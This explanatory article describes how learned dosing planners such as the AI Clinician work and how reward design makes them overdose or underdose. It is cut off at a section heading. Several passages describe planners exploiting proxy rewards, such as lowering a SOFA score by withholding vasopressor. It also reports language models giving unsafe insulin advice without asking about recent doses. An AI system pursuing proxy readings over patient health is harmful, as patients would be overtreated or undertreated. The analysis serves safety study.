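# AI-guided dosing and treatment planning: how it can fail and what must be shown before patients are treated

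## How does a learned treatment planner choose a dose?

A learned treatment planner is software that chooses doses or treatments over time by a rule it has learned from the records of past patients or from a simulator, a computer model that predicts how patients respond to doses. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) lists work on sepsis, mechanical ventilation, anaesthesia, diabetes, epilepsy and cancer. In most of this work, researchers train a planner on old records and estimate how well it would have done, but do not test it on patients.

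An influential example is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues described in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). For patients with sepsis, a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure, it picks a dose of fluid and a dose of blood-pressure medication every four hours. Doctors disagree widely about how much of each to give. Choosing these doses is hard partly because of what happens to any drug after it enters the body.

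### Dose, concentration and effect

Pharmacologists divide the study of how a dose acts into two parts. Pharmacokinetics is how the dose produces a concentration of the drug in the blood and how that concentration then falls. Pharmacodynamics is how the concentration produces an effect.

For most drugs, the body removes a constant fraction of what is present each hour, so the concentration C follows C(t) = C₀·e^(−kt), where C₀ is the starting concentration and k is the fraction removed per unit of time. The half-life, the time the concentration takes to fall by half, equals 0.693 × V/CL, according to StatPearls' *Elimination Half-Life of Drugs* (2025). V is the volume of distribution, the volume of fluid in which the drug appears to have dissolved, and CL is the clearance, the volume of blood plasma the body cleans of the drug per hour.

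Every drug also has a therapeutic window, the range of exposure that is high enough to work and low enough to avoid unacceptable harm. The window is wide for most drugs. FDA's *Setting and Implementing Standards for Narrow Therapeutic Index Drugs*, an explainer from the US drug regulator, lists the blood thinner warfarin and the thyroid hormone levothyroxine among the exceptions, for which a small change in dose can make treatment fail or cause a life-threatening side effect.

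As an example, an invented drug has a therapeutic window of 3 to 8 mg per litre, a volume of distribution of 20 litres and a half-life of 12 hours. A nurse injects 100 mg every 12 hours. The simplest model treats the body as one well-stirred compartment, so the first injection immediately produces a concentration of 100/20 = 5 mg per litre. Twelve hours later, half of that remains, and the next injection adds another 5 mg per litre.

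| Injection | Peak, just after (mg/L) | Level 12 hours later (mg/L) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 8.75 | 4.38 |
| 4 | 9.38 | 4.69 |
| 5 | 9.69 | 4.84 |
| Plateau | 10.0 | 5.0 |

The peaks climb as 5 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), which adds up to twice the first peak. At the plateau, the body removes as much drug between injections as each injection adds. University of Lausanne's *Repeated Administration* gives the general ratio of plateau to first dose as 1/(1 − e^(−kτ)), where k is the elimination rate constant and τ is the interval between doses. When τ equals one half-life, the ratio is 2. The epilepsy drug phenobarbital has a half-life of about 100 hours, so one tablet a day gives a ratio of about 6.5, and the patient needs more than two weeks to come close to the plateau.

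The invented drug's dose would seem slightly too low after the first injection, because the level falls below 3 mg per litre before the second. By the third injection, the same dose pushes the level above the window. If the patient's kidneys fail and clearance halves, the half-life doubles to 24 hours, the accumulation ratio rises to 3.4, and the peaks climb toward 17 mg per litre on the same prescription.

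Real patients are more complicated than a single stirred compartment. According to StatPearls, the textbook half-life assumes healthy kidneys and liver and no interacting drugs, conditions rarely met on a ward. Some drugs also saturate the organs that remove them. Phenytoin, another epilepsy drug, does this, so past a certain point a small increase in dose can produce a large jump in concentration (StatPearls 2024, on steady-state dosing).

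A drug's effect is often described with the maximum-effect model, which *Application of Pharmacokinetic-Pharmacodynamic Modeling in Drug Delivery* traces to the idea that drugs work by occupying receptors, which are limited in number. In its usual form the model is E = Emax × C/(EC50 + C), where E is the effect, C is the drug's concentration, Emax is the largest possible effect, and EC50 is the concentration that produces half of it. Doubling the concentration from EC50 raises the effect from 50% to 67% of the maximum, and doubling it again raises it only to 80%. Harm may not level off in the same way, so increasing the dose to gain the last part of the benefit can add a lot of harm.

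Effects also arrive late. The drug may have to travel from the blood to the tissue where it acts, or the body may first have to convert it into an active form. It may also act indirectly, by changing how fast the body makes or breaks down another substance. *Implementation of pharmacokinetic and pharmacodynamic strategies in early research phases* describes these mechanisms. Rapid-acting insulin, for example, keeps lowering blood glucose for several hours, so someone who sees a high reading after one hour and injects again may end up with two doses working at once. Diabetes clinicians call this stacking, and it can push glucose dangerously low.

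A sensible next dose depends on the doses the patient has already received, how fast their body clears the drug, and effects that have yet to appear.

### One decision in the language of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that train software using the rewards that follow its actions. It has few basic terms, and one decision by the AI Clinician illustrates nearly all of them.

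A patient with sepsis is in intensive care with low blood pressure. The doctor can give intravenous fluid, a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure by tightening the blood vessels), or both. The doctor makes both decisions again every four hours.

The *state* is the information about a patient that the planner uses to choose a dose. Komorowski's group described each four-hour block by 48 variables, including age, chronic illness, vital signs, laboratory values and the treatment received so far. They sorted all the blocks into 750 clusters of similar patients, so a patient's state at a given moment is just the cluster they belong to.

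The *action* is the treatment for the next four hours, one of 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels. The fluid levels range from none to more than 530 millilitres, and the vasopressor levels from none to more than 0.45 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute.

The *reward* is the number the planner is trained to maximise. Here the planner received it only once, at the end, as plus 100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and minus 100 if not. It received no reward for changes in blood pressure. Other designs reward intermediate readings. *Reinforcement learning as an innovative model-based approach* (Ribba, 2023) describes a planner for the anaesthetic propofol whose reward grew as a brain-activity index came closer to its target. Getting feedback within seconds makes learning much easier, but this reward also makes the index the planner's goal.

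A *policy* is a rule that maps each state to an action. The doctors' decisions in the records also form a policy, called the clinicians' policy, and the planner is meant to find a better one.

For each patient cluster, or state, and each treatment, the researchers counted how often patients moved to each cluster over the next four hours and converted the counts into probabilities. These probabilities are used to calculate the expected value of each dose. Suppose that in some state a moderate vasopressor dose leads with 90% probability to a state worth +60 and with 10% probability to one worth −40. Its expected value is 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 40 = 50. If a higher dose leads to the same two states with probabilities of 70% and 30%, its expected value is 30, so the policy selects the moderate dose. The value of each later state depends on the best action available there, so the computer repeats the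 calculation over all 750 states until the choices stop changing.

A discount factor of 0.99 per step slightly reduces the value of later rewards. A reward of 100 received after 18 steps, or 72 hours, is worth about 83 at the start, so the planner gives late deaths nearly as much weight as early ones.

This scheme assumes that the current state contains everything relevant about the past. With the invented drug above, a state that held only the patient's present symptoms would be the same before the first injection and before the fourth if the drug had not yet taken effect, but the safe dose would differ. The AI Clinician's state did include fluids and vasopressors already given, but it could include only recorded information, and only in as much detail as 750 clusters allow.

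### What the AI Clinician originally reported

Komorowski and colleagues developed the system using 17,083 intensive-care admissions with sepsis from MIMIC-III, a public database from a Boston teaching hospital. They used 80% of these admissions to build 500 candidate models and the other 20% to choose among them, keeping the model whose policy had the highest lower bound on its estimated value. Then they tested that policy on a separate American database with 79,073 admissions to 128 intensive care units. The second database had no 90-day survival data, so they used death in hospital as the outcome instead.

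On the scale from −100 to +100, the clinicians' policy had an estimated median value of 56.9 in the test data, and the AI policy 84.5. The AI policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor on average. Under it, patients would have been on vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with the actual 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give doses close to the AI policy's recommendations, and it was higher the further the dose was above or below the recommendation.

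The group concluded that the AI's choice was "on average reliably higher" in value than the clinicians'. No patient in the study received a dose because the AI Clinician recommended it. The 84.5 was estimated from the outcomes of patients whom doctors treated by their own judgement, and critics have since disputed how much such estimates can show. The group itself called for prospective trials in the 2018 paper. Later teams ran hazard tests and bedside studies. The original result is now of historical interest as evidence about treatment, but *Corticosteroids in septic shock*, a review from October 2026, cites the system as an influential example of method.

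### Other ways to compute a dose

Clinicians can also set doses with older, simpler tools than reinforcement learning. The oldest is a fixed formula. StatPearls gives two for a drug injected into a vein: the loading dose is the desired concentration times V, and the maintenance dose is the desired concentration times CL times the interval. For the invented drug and an average target of 5 mg per litre, these give 100 mg at the start, then about 69 mg every 12 hours. The level then settles between roughly 3.5 and 6.9 mg per litre, inside the window. A pharmacist can check the arithmetic by hand. The formula's weakness is that it uses only the patient data someone enters, and a clearance measured on Monday may be wrong by Wednesday.

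A model-based controller repeatedly measures the patient's response and corrects the dose. Its main medical success is automated insulin delivery, in which an algorithm uses readings from a glucose sensor under the skin to control an insulin pump. Galeano, Mobilia and colleagues (2026) report in *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes* that these systems commonly adjust insulin every five minutes and forecast glucose 30 to 60 minutes ahead. Most use model predictive control. The algorithm uses a mathematical model of how insulin and food affect glucose to choose the insulin rate that keeps the forecast closest to the target, and it repeats the calculation with each new reading.

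Some insulin pumps use a simpler scheme, proportional-integral-derivative control, which adds up terms for how far glucose is from the target, how much error has built up, and how fast glucose is changing. It doesn't forecast the effect of a meal, so, as *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* points out, it can respond only once glucose has moved.

Reinforcement learning differs from a conventional controller mainly in where the dosing rule comes from. Ribba explains that in classical model-based dosing, scientists first fit a model to the patient, then simulate various schedules to find a good one. A reinforcement learner can learn the model and the rule together. It can also use many more measurements and handle decisions too numerous to search by hand. For example, a yes-or-no choice about propofol every five seconds makes more than 16 million possible sequences in two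 minutes. However, nobody writes the rule down, so checking it means testing its behaviour. The distinction is less clear in practice, since some insulin controllers adapt to their users and many reinforcement learners are trained on a pharmacological model.

A language model that recommends treatment generates text in response to a description of the patient. It usually chooses a dose without using an explicit reward for the patient's outcome or a running estimate of the drug in the body. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) gave three kidney-failure cases to the free versions of six systems in mid-2025. On average, 63% of the antibiotic doses agreed with the literature, ranging from 28% for Google Gemini to 94% for OpenEvidence, a tool built on medical publications. When the same person asked the same system the same question three times, the highest daily dose was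 up to eleven times the lowest.

Those models are more than a year old, so their scores are little evidence about current ones. A more recent experiment points to a problem that better general ability may not fix. In *Accounting for Insulin-on-board in Large Language Model Advice about Pediatric Hyperglycemia*, Healey, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote 120 basic questions from imaginary caregivers of a diabetic child with high glucose. They counted how often a model advised insulin right away without an adequate warning about insulin still active from an earlier dose. The rate ranged from 34% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 to 98% for ChatGPT's consumer version. Such answers became very rare when the question mentioned a recent insulin dose or meal. The models could evidently use that information, but when it was missing they often neither asked for it nor warned about the gap, and so, in the terms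 used above, chose an action based on an incomplete state.

### Advice and automatic delivery

However a planner computes a dose, its output can either advise a doctor or be delivered directly to the patient. The AI Clinician's designers meant it to suggest a course of action to a doctor. An insulin system delivers the dose itself. At one adjustment every five minutes, it makes 288 decisions a day, and nobody reviews them one by one. On nearly all current systems, though, the user still has to enter the carbohydrates in each meal.

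Systems that deliver doses automatically can have stronger evidence behind them than systems that only recommend doses. Galeano and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 12 randomised trials in which automated insulin delivery raised the time spent in the target glucose range by about 11 percentage points, with no significant increase in severe low-glucose episodes. No comparable body of trials supported the AI Clinician in 2018. But insulin dosing is guided by more frequent sensor readings and a better-studied response than sepsis treatment is.

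Zhao argues that the evidence demanded of a planner should rise with how immediately and irreversibly its actions take effect. That seems right, but when a planner only gives advice, a doctor may accept, change, delay or ignore its recommendation. Patients then receive the treatment of the doctor and the software combined, which a study of the software's policy alone does not measure.

### Why the learning cannot happen on patients

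A reinforcement learner for games learns what a move is worth by trying it, so during training it tries bad moves, loses, and starts again. The AI Clinician's table has 750 states and 25 actions, which makes 18,750 combinations. Trying each combination only five times on patients would take 93,750 treatment decisions, and some would mean withholding vasopressors from a patient in shock or giving the maximum dose to someone who needed none. The result of each trial could take up to 90 days. In *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications*, Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) call such exploration on patients unsafe and infeasible.

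The objection to letting software experiment on people is the risk of serious harm, and researchers do allow it when the stakes are low. In HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages walking, a badly timed message only annoys the user for a moment. The app learns when to send suggestions by sending some and counting the user's steps over the next half hour.

For drugs with serious effects, that leaves a planner two ways to learn. It can practise on simulated patients, where a fatal dose harms no one. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) simulates sepsis by combining simplified equations of physiology with a neural network fitted to MIMIC-III, the same database that the AI Clinician used. Or it can learn offline, from a fixed set of past records, without trying any treatment itself. The danger then is that it may overestimate the value of an action that doctors rarely or never took, because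 the records contain almost no evidence to correct the estimate. A planner that looks for the highest value tends to choose these overestimated actions, and Nambiar and colleagues explain that this is how standard algorithms can end up selecting unsafe treatments. Komorowski's group guarded against this by leaving out any transition that appeared fewer than five times in their training data, so that the AI Clinician chose only among treatments that doctors had given reasonably often.

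## Why can aiming for normal values cause an overdose?

A reward that depends only on survival, like the AI Clinician's, is hard to learn from because many decisions come before the outcome. So researchers often reward a planner for something they can measure every few hours, such as how close a patient's blood pressure, clotting time or glucose is to a normal or target level.

Normal ranges mostly come from healthy people who aren't taking the drug. A patient on a high dose of a vasopressor may have the same blood pressure as a healthy person who takes none, but also has to cope with the drug's other effects. A reward based only on blood pressure gives both the same score. Training an AI on this reward can lead to excessive restoration, which means pushing a value such as blood pressure further or faster towards normal than the patient can safely tolerate.

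Aiming for normal values can cause an overdose because doses take effect late, the reward leaves out the harm that treatment does, the measured value is a poor proxy for health, or some damage is permanent.

### Doses that are still taking effect

Suppose a patient's reading is 10 units too low. Each unit of a drug eventually raises it by 1, but only half of the remaining effect appears at each step. At each step, a simple planner gives one unit of drug for each unit of shortfall and ignores the effect still to come from earlier doses.

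| Step | Value relative to target | Effect still to come from earlier doses | Dose given now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | −5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | +2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 4 | +3.75 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Eventually | +5 | 0 | 0 |

At step 2 the gap has closed and the planner stops. By then the patient has received 15 units of drug, when 10 would have been enough. Each of the two doses still has 2.5 units of effect to come, so the value ends 5 units too high.

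The remedy is to subtract the pending effect from the shortfall before choosing a dose. At step 1, the shortfall and the pending effect are both 5, so the right dose is zero, and the value settles on the target. Insulin pumps make the same correction when they subtract "insulin on board".

A reinforcement learner's reward includes later steps, but it can learn from the overshoot only if its state reflects the pending doses. A patient who is 5 units short needs nothing more if 5 units are already pending, and 5 units if none are. A planner that has only the current value must treat both cases alike. If the cases are equally common, the dose with the smallest average squared error is 2.5 units, which is too much for one patient and too little for the other.

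Basu, Legault and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of using Reinforcement Learning in Precision Drug Dosing*, warn that ignoring delayed and prolonged effects can lead to toxic overdoses. They found that most earlier work on glucose control had treated the current glucose reading as a sufficient description of the patient. Their solution is to add one number to the state, the "effective action", which keeps a running total of past doses and shrinks it at each step:

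e(t) = λ·e(t−1) + a(t−1)

Here a is the dose, e is the effective action, and λ is the fraction of a dose's effect that remains from one step to the next. In the example above, λ is ½. One step after the first dose, the effective action is 10, and half of that, 5 units, has yet to appear.

They first tested this on a toy task, pushing a block along a slippery floor, in which the planner was given the block's position but not its speed. The same learning algorithm did consistently better with the extra number. They then trained a planner to control glucose in one simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. It performed about as well as a neural network with a memory of past readings and doses, and needed much less computing time and memory.

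The method assumes that a drug's effect fades exponentially, that the effects of successive doses add up, and that no other drug interferes. It handles long-lasting effects, but not a delay before they begin. It also needs roughly the right λ, which differs between patients. Suppose that in the example only a quarter of the remaining effect appears per step, while the planner assumes a half. The planner then gives 10 units, then 2.5, 1.25 and about 0.3, and the value ends about 4 units too high, which is nearly as bad as if it had ignored the pending doses.

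### Harm that the reward leaves out

Even with perfect knowledge of pending doses, a planner can reach its target exactly and still give too much drug. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019), co-written by three of the AI Clinician's creators, warns that rewarding only blood pressure targets may produce a planner that causes long-term harm through excessive vasopressor doses. The paper offers this as an example rather than an experimental result. If the reward has no term for the dose or its side effects, any movement towards the target raises the reward, however much drug it takes.

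Closing the last part of the gap to a normal reading can take the most drug. Under the maximum-effect model described earlier, reaching 90% of a drug's largest effect takes nine times the EC50 concentration, and reaching 95% takes nineteen times. If a normal reading requires 95%, a planner with no dose term will more than double the concentration to go from 90% to 95%.

An obvious remedy is to subtract points from the reward for each unit of drug. Petersen, Yang and colleagues (2018) did this in *Precision medicine as a control problem*, using a simulator of the immune response to sepsis. Their planner could suppress or boost twelve cytokines, the small proteins that immune cells use to signal to one another. It gained 250 points for a cure and lost 250 for a death. At every other step, it gained points if tissue damage fell and lost points if it rose. At each of these steps, it also lost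 one point for each unit of treatment strength, added up over the twelve cytokines. The group added this drug penalty because real drugs have side effects that the simulator did not include.

In the simulator, the planner cut mortality from just under half to 0.8% across 500 types of patient. But the size of the penalty was not based on any measured side effect. The group set the penalty for a single step at about a hundredth of the reward for a cure, so that survival would remain the main goal. Yet if the penalty averages one point per step, it adds up to 500 points over a 500-step treatment before discounting, which is twice the reward for a cure. The penalty also counts a unit of suppression as equally harmful for every cytokine, which is unlikely to be true.

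Too large a penalty on drug use leads to undertreatment. Suppose the reward is minus the square of the remaining shortfall, minus c points for each unit of drug, and each unit raises the value by 1. The best dose is then the shortfall minus c/2. With a shortfall of 10 and c = 4, the planner gives 8 units and leaves the patient 2 units short. With c = 20, it gives nothing. A patient who is only 2 units short gets no treatment even when c = 4. Someone has to choose c, and a simulator without side effects can't be used to check that choice.

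Basu and colleagues faced the same choice with insulin. Their reward penalises high insulin doses as well as high and low glucose. If glucose falls below 70 or rises above 200 mg per decilitre, the simulation ends with a penalty of 100 points. They justify the dose penalty by the risk of insulin resistance, in which the body stops responding to small doses. But the penalty discourages large doses in general, even though one may be right after a large meal.

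Researchers can include a harm directly in the reward if they can measure or predict it. *Precision Dosing in Presence of Multiobjective Therapies by Integrating Reinforcement Learning* describes a planner for givinostat, a drug for polycythaemia vera, a blood cancer in which the body makes too many blood cells. The planner earns points for keeping three blood measurements in their target ranges. If platelets fall below 75 billion per litre or white cells below 3 billion per litre, the reward drops to zero, its minimum, regardless of the other readings. This rule strongly penalises severe blood toxicity, but it covers only harms that appear in those counts.

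Radiotherapy planners have to weigh harm explicitly, because any dose that kills a tumour also injures the tissue around it. *A clinical decision support system for AI-assisted decision-making in response-adaptive radiotherapy (ARCliDS)* multiplies the probability of controlling the tumour by the probability of avoiding complications. A plan that is certain to cause complications scores zero even if it is certain to control the tumour. The system then adds a bonus for meeting clinical goals, which for lung cancer is 2 points if the probability of tumour control is above 70% and that of complications is below 17.2%. A plan that misses those targets gets 1 point if tumour control is above 50% and complications are below 50%.

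The bonuses can affect the score more than the product does. A plan with 71% control and 17% complications scores 2.59, while one with 85% control and 18% complications scores only 1.70 because it narrowly misses the complication goal. Many patients would surely prefer the second plan. Both probabilities also come from a model, so this kind of reward accounts for harm only as accurately as the model predicts it.

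### Readings that stand in poorly for health

A planner can also overtreat because its reward is only loosely tied to the patient's health. Petersen's group saw a version of this mismatch during training. After about 125 simulated treatments, the total reward reached an early peak even though few patients were healing, so anyone watching only the reward would have thought training was going well. With more training, the planner kept nearly all its patients alive but cured almost none before the time limit. It learned to cure them only after about a thousand treatments.

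*DeepEN* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner for tube feeding in intensive care that sets calories, protein and water every four hours. The planner gains 15 points if the patient survives and loses 15 if the patient dies. It also earns intermediate points for three blood measurements, glucose, phosphate and sodium, which carry equal weight because the group found no strong evidence for favouring one over another.

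This design is careful in some ways. The group scored each measurement over the period in which feeding should affect it: 4 hours for glucose, 8 to 16 for phosphate and 12 to 24 for sodium. This at least links a delayed effect to the right decision. They also limited the typical total of these intermediate points to a fifth of the survival reward. When they varied that share, estimated mortality was 22.1% with no intermediate points and 18.8% with the share they chose. The larger the share beyond that, the less the planner optimised for survival. These estimates come from past records and confounding can distort them, but they fit the idea that some reward for normal values helps learning and too much competes with the goal of survival.

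More worryingly, the scoring formula gives the most points at the middle of the target range and deducts the same number for equal distances above and below it. The target range for glucose is 100 to 180 mg per decilitre, so the middle is 140, and a reading of 40 scores the same as a reading of 240. Although a reading of 240 needs attention, 40 is an emergency that can cause seizures and coma.

The planner also averages the readings within each period. If glucose swings from 50 to 230 within four hours, the average can be an ideal 140. The planner's inputs include how fast many values are changing, but its reward depends only on their levels. Doctors raise a long-standing low sodium slowly because rapid correction can injure the brain, but two patients who reach the same sodium level at different speeds can get the same score for that period. The group acknowledges that its handcrafted reward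 may not capture everything that matters in nutrition.

Equal weights are also a medical judgement, because they imply that a given deviation in phosphate, relative to its range, matters about as much as the same deviation in glucose.

Sometimes the measurement includes the treatment itself. In MedGym, the sepsis simulator mentioned earlier, Wang and colleagues base the reward on the SOFA score, which hospitals use to rate organ failure. The score's circulation component depends on the vasopressor dose, with cut-offs at 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25 micrograms per kilogram per minute. When doctors choose the dose, it reflects the patient's condition, because they give more to patients whose circulation is failing. But when a planner chooses the dose, it can improve the score by giving less drug, whether or not the patient's circulation has recovered. The reward also penalizes vasopressor use separately,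 so it counts the drug twice. Here the likely error is undertreatment, unless the harm of low blood pressure soon appears in another part of the score, such as urine output.

One safeguard is to train a planner on a convenient measurement but judge it by outcomes that patients care about. *Optimizing warfarin dosing for patients with atrial fibrillation using machine learning* describes a planner trained on 22,502 patients to keep a standard clotting measure between 2 and 3. The researchers then examined, in 5,730 patients from another trial, how each treatment centre's agreement with the planner's advice related to strokes, other clots and major bleeding. The centres may have differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison. The most direct test of whether a measurement is a good proxy for health is to randomise patients to targets closer to or further from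 normal, as the trials in the next section did.

### Making overshoot cost more than undershoot

The glucose example suggests a simple change, penalizing errors more heavily in the more dangerous direction. Heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, shows how this works and its drawbacks. Too much can cause bleeding, and too little can allow a clot. Doctors monitor it with a clotting time called the aPTT.

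*Development and Validation of Heparin Dosing Policies Using an Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a common type of reward, which is about +1 when the aPTT is between 60 and 100 seconds and about −1 outside that range. A patient at 105 seconds and a patient at 200 seconds both score about −1, though the second is in far more danger of bleeding. This reward does little to make the planner treat the second patient more urgently, or favor the safe middle of the range over its edge.

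*Model Based Reinforcement Learning for Personalized Heparin Dosing* (He and Mintz, 2023) compared three ways of scoring the aPTT in 25 simulated patients over ten days, using the same basic dosing method for each.

- When the score depended only on whether the patient was in or out of range, the best version kept patients in range 59.6% of the time.
- When it measured how far outside the range a patient was, the best version reached 82.4%.
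- When it measured the distance from the middle of the range, the best version reached 87.7%.

A standard dosing protocol based on body weight achieved 55.6%. He and Mintz explain that the first two scores allow the planner to keep a patient at the edge of the range, where a small error in estimating the patient's response pushes them out of it. The simulated patients followed the same equations as the planner's own model, so real patients would probably do worse. Still, the comparison shows that the shape of the reward can matter as much as the quality of the dosing model.

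All three scores weighted overshoot and undershoot equally. He and Mintz note that the two may carry different risks in practice and that their method could weight them differently, but they did not test this.

As a rough calculation, suppose the planner is penalized for each second the aPTT is above or below 80 seconds, and the actual aPTT differs from the one it aims for by a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 15 seconds. If each second above 80 is penalized r times as heavily as each second below, the best policy is to aim so that the actual aPTT exceeds 80 seconds with probability 1/(1 + r).

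| Cost of overshoot relative to undershoot | aPTT the planner aims for | Above 100 seconds | Below 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 seconds | 9% | 9% |
| 3 | 70 seconds | 2% | 25% |
| 9 | 61 seconds | 0.5% | 48% |

Penalizing overshoot three times as heavily removes most of the dangerously high readings but leaves a quarter of all readings too low. A ninefold penalty leaves almost half too low. Changing the penalty only trades one error for the other, while better predictions would reduce both.

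Whether too high or too low a dose deserves the larger penalty depends on the patient as well as the drug. In *Estimation of Warfarin Dosage with Reinforcement Learning*, Vats (2021) judged that giving too little warfarin was worse than giving too much, because an underdosed patient would still be at risk of a clot. For a patient who has just had a brain haemorrhage, most doctors would say that giving too much is worse.

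### Damage that does not reverse

When effects are reversible, a planner can correct an overshoot by giving less next time. With permanent damage it cannot.

*Restorative Control and the Limits of Safe Model Discrimination* (Myers, 2026) studies this problem mathematically for treatments that end after a limited time and should leave a lasting recovery. Its motivating example is chronic myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Some patients can stop taking their drug and keep the disease under control, but the treatment before stopping has its own risks. In one trial Myers cites, 16.5% and 23.5% of patients in two groups taking the drug nilotinib had cardiovascular events over ten years, compared with 3.6% of those taking imatinib.

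In the model, a single health value has two stable states, degraded and healthy, with a threshold between them. In Myers's numerical example, the degraded state is at 0, the threshold is at 1 and the healthy state is at 3. If treatment stops when the value has reached only 0.9, the value falls back to 0, but if treatment stops once the value is clearly past 1, it continues to 3 without further help.

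For such a patient, a reward for closeness to normal favours continuing treatment all the way from 1 to 3, even though the body would make that change without the drug and the extra treatment adds damage. It also rewards holding the value at 0.9 indefinitely, which never cures the patient. Petersen's group avoided the second problem by counting a simulated patient as healed only after at least 12 hours without treatment.

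Crossing the ridge takes a minimum amount of cumulative exposure, the total treatment a patient has received, which Myers measures by the damage it can cause. A weak dose cannot overcome the pull back towards the degraded state, so it causes damage without making progress. A strong dose moves the value faster but also causes damage faster. At each point on the way up, some dose gives the least exposure per unit of progress. Adding up these smallest amounts from the degraded state to the ridge gives a lower limit on exposure for every schedule, including those with pauses.

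The treatment can go through two routes, such as two different drugs, and there are two possible models of the patient. Only the first route does damage under model 1, and only the second does under model 2. The routes harm different organs, and each organ fails once its damage reaches a fixed tolerance. A doctor who knew which model was true could cure the patient without damage by using the harmless route, but the difficulty is that the doctor does not know.

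Myers proves that if the minimum exposure needed for a cure is greater than the sum of the two tolerances, no preset treatment that is safe under both models can cure the patient under either. Any exposure that does not go through one route goes through the other, so the damage under model 1 plus the damage under model 2 equals the total exposure. If a treatment is safe under both models, each amount of damage is below its tolerance, so the total exposure is below the sum of the tolerances and too low for a cure.

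Suppose the first organ tolerates an exposure of 3, the second tolerates 4, and crossing the ridge takes at least 8. Sending 4 through each route makes the first organ fail if model 1 is true. Sending 2 through the first route and 6 through the second spares the first organ but makes the second fail if model 2 is true. Every other way of dividing 8 also exceeds at least one organ's tolerance, because the tolerances add up to only 7.

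If an exposure of 5 is enough, the doctor can divide it in proportion to the tolerances, with about 2.1 through the first route and 2.9 through the second. Both organs then survive, even if no one finds out which model is true. This requires an actual schedule that completes the crossing with an exposure of 5. A theoretical minimum of 5 isn't enough, because it leaves out a safety margin and the way accumulated damage holds back recovery. In Myers's numerical example, the minimum is 0.504 and a schedule that works needs 0.512, so the two are close. The tolerances in that example add up to only 0.1, so no preset treatment can be both safe and effective.

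The theorem covers only treatments fixed in advance. A planner that monitors the patient might detect which route is harmful and switch. Myers shows that, with perfect, continuous measurements, an arbitrarily small test dose would reveal the harmful route. But real measurements are noisy, and in this model an organ close to failure changes the health value only slightly.

In the numerical example, the planner takes 100 measurements. Myers calculates that a policy with a 90% chance of safely curing the patient under model 1 has at least an 87% chance of organ failure if model 2 is true. With a tenth of the measurement noise, this minimum falls to about 48%. If the planner must avoid any risk of organ failure under both models, it cannot cure anyone with any finite number of these noisy measurements. Feedback can therefore help a great deal, but only if the measurements reveal damage before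 it becomes serious.

Myers calls the model stylised. It has one health value and only two possible explanations of the patient, and it assumes that everything is known exactly except which explanation is true. It cannot be used to set a dose for a leukaemia patient. It can be used to identify a situation in which better tuning of a preset schedule cannot help, and the only options are a better measurement, a less damaging treatment or a less ambitious goal. Adding more possible explanations would not remove the obstacle, because the treatment would still have to be safe under these two.

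### Treating in the wrong order

Irreversible damage can also make a helpful treatment harmful if the treatment is given too early. *A Control-Theoretic Model of Damage Accumulation and Boundedness in Biological Aging* (Barkman, 2026) divides the damage of ageing into two kinds. The body can repair the first kind if something stimulates its repair systems. The second kind, which the body cannot reliably detect or correct, includes clones of cells that share a cancer-promoting mutation.

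Stimulating repair makes cells multiply, including mutant ones. Barkman represents cancer risk as the rate of cell multiplication times the number of mutant cells, divided by the strength of the immune system. Suppose a treatment doubles the rate of multiplication. If doctors give it first, the risk doubles. If they first remove half the mutant cells and strengthen the immune system by half, the risk after the same treatment is 2 × 0.5 / 1.5, or about two thirds of its original level.

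In Barkman's simulations, mutant clones grew past a danger threshold more often when repair came first. The paper recommends finding and removing the clones, then restoring immunity, then stimulating repair in pulses, and continuing to remove new clones afterwards. A planner rewarded for youthful readings would tend to stimulate repair first, because that improves the readings soonest and the cancer appears much later.

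This result is theoretical and uses no data from patients or animals. The risk formula assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to the stimulation of repair, so the simulations illustrate this assumption more than they test it. The model also leaves out differences between tissues and competition among cells. Still, the assumption is biologically plausible, and the example shows how a treatment could bring measured values closer to normal while increasing a danger they do not reflect.

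Zhavoronkov and Mishra (2026), in *Control Laws in Aging and Longevity*, suggest that such treatments should aim for adequate function, such as enough kidney filtration or muscle strength, rather than youthful values. The thresholds can vary from person to person. For instance, an acceptable proportion of red cells in the blood depends on sex and the altitude where someone lives.

Zhavoronkov and Mishra's scoring formula also penalises the planner at the end of treatment for irreversible damage, cancer risk, immune risk and the loss of future treatment options. They include these terms to stop a planner from improving measured function while hidden damage builds up. In principle, this formula covers more of the problems described here than any of the other rewards. But to use it, someone would have to measure the hidden damage and decide how much weight to give each term. Zhavoronkov and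 Mishra illustrate their framework with a small model of an ageing mouse liver, and have not yet trained a planner on real data about how treatments change the body.

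## What happened in trials that pushed patients closer to normal?

Rewarding a planner for normal readings assumes that patients do better the closer they are to normal. Doctors made the same assumption about several treatments long before anyone trained a planner, and then tested it by randomly assigning patients to a more normal or a less normal target. People chose the targets and, in most of the trials, also adjusted the doses. But a planner with the same target would push patients in the same direction, so these trials are the best available guide to how patients would fare.

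### Blood glucose in intensive care

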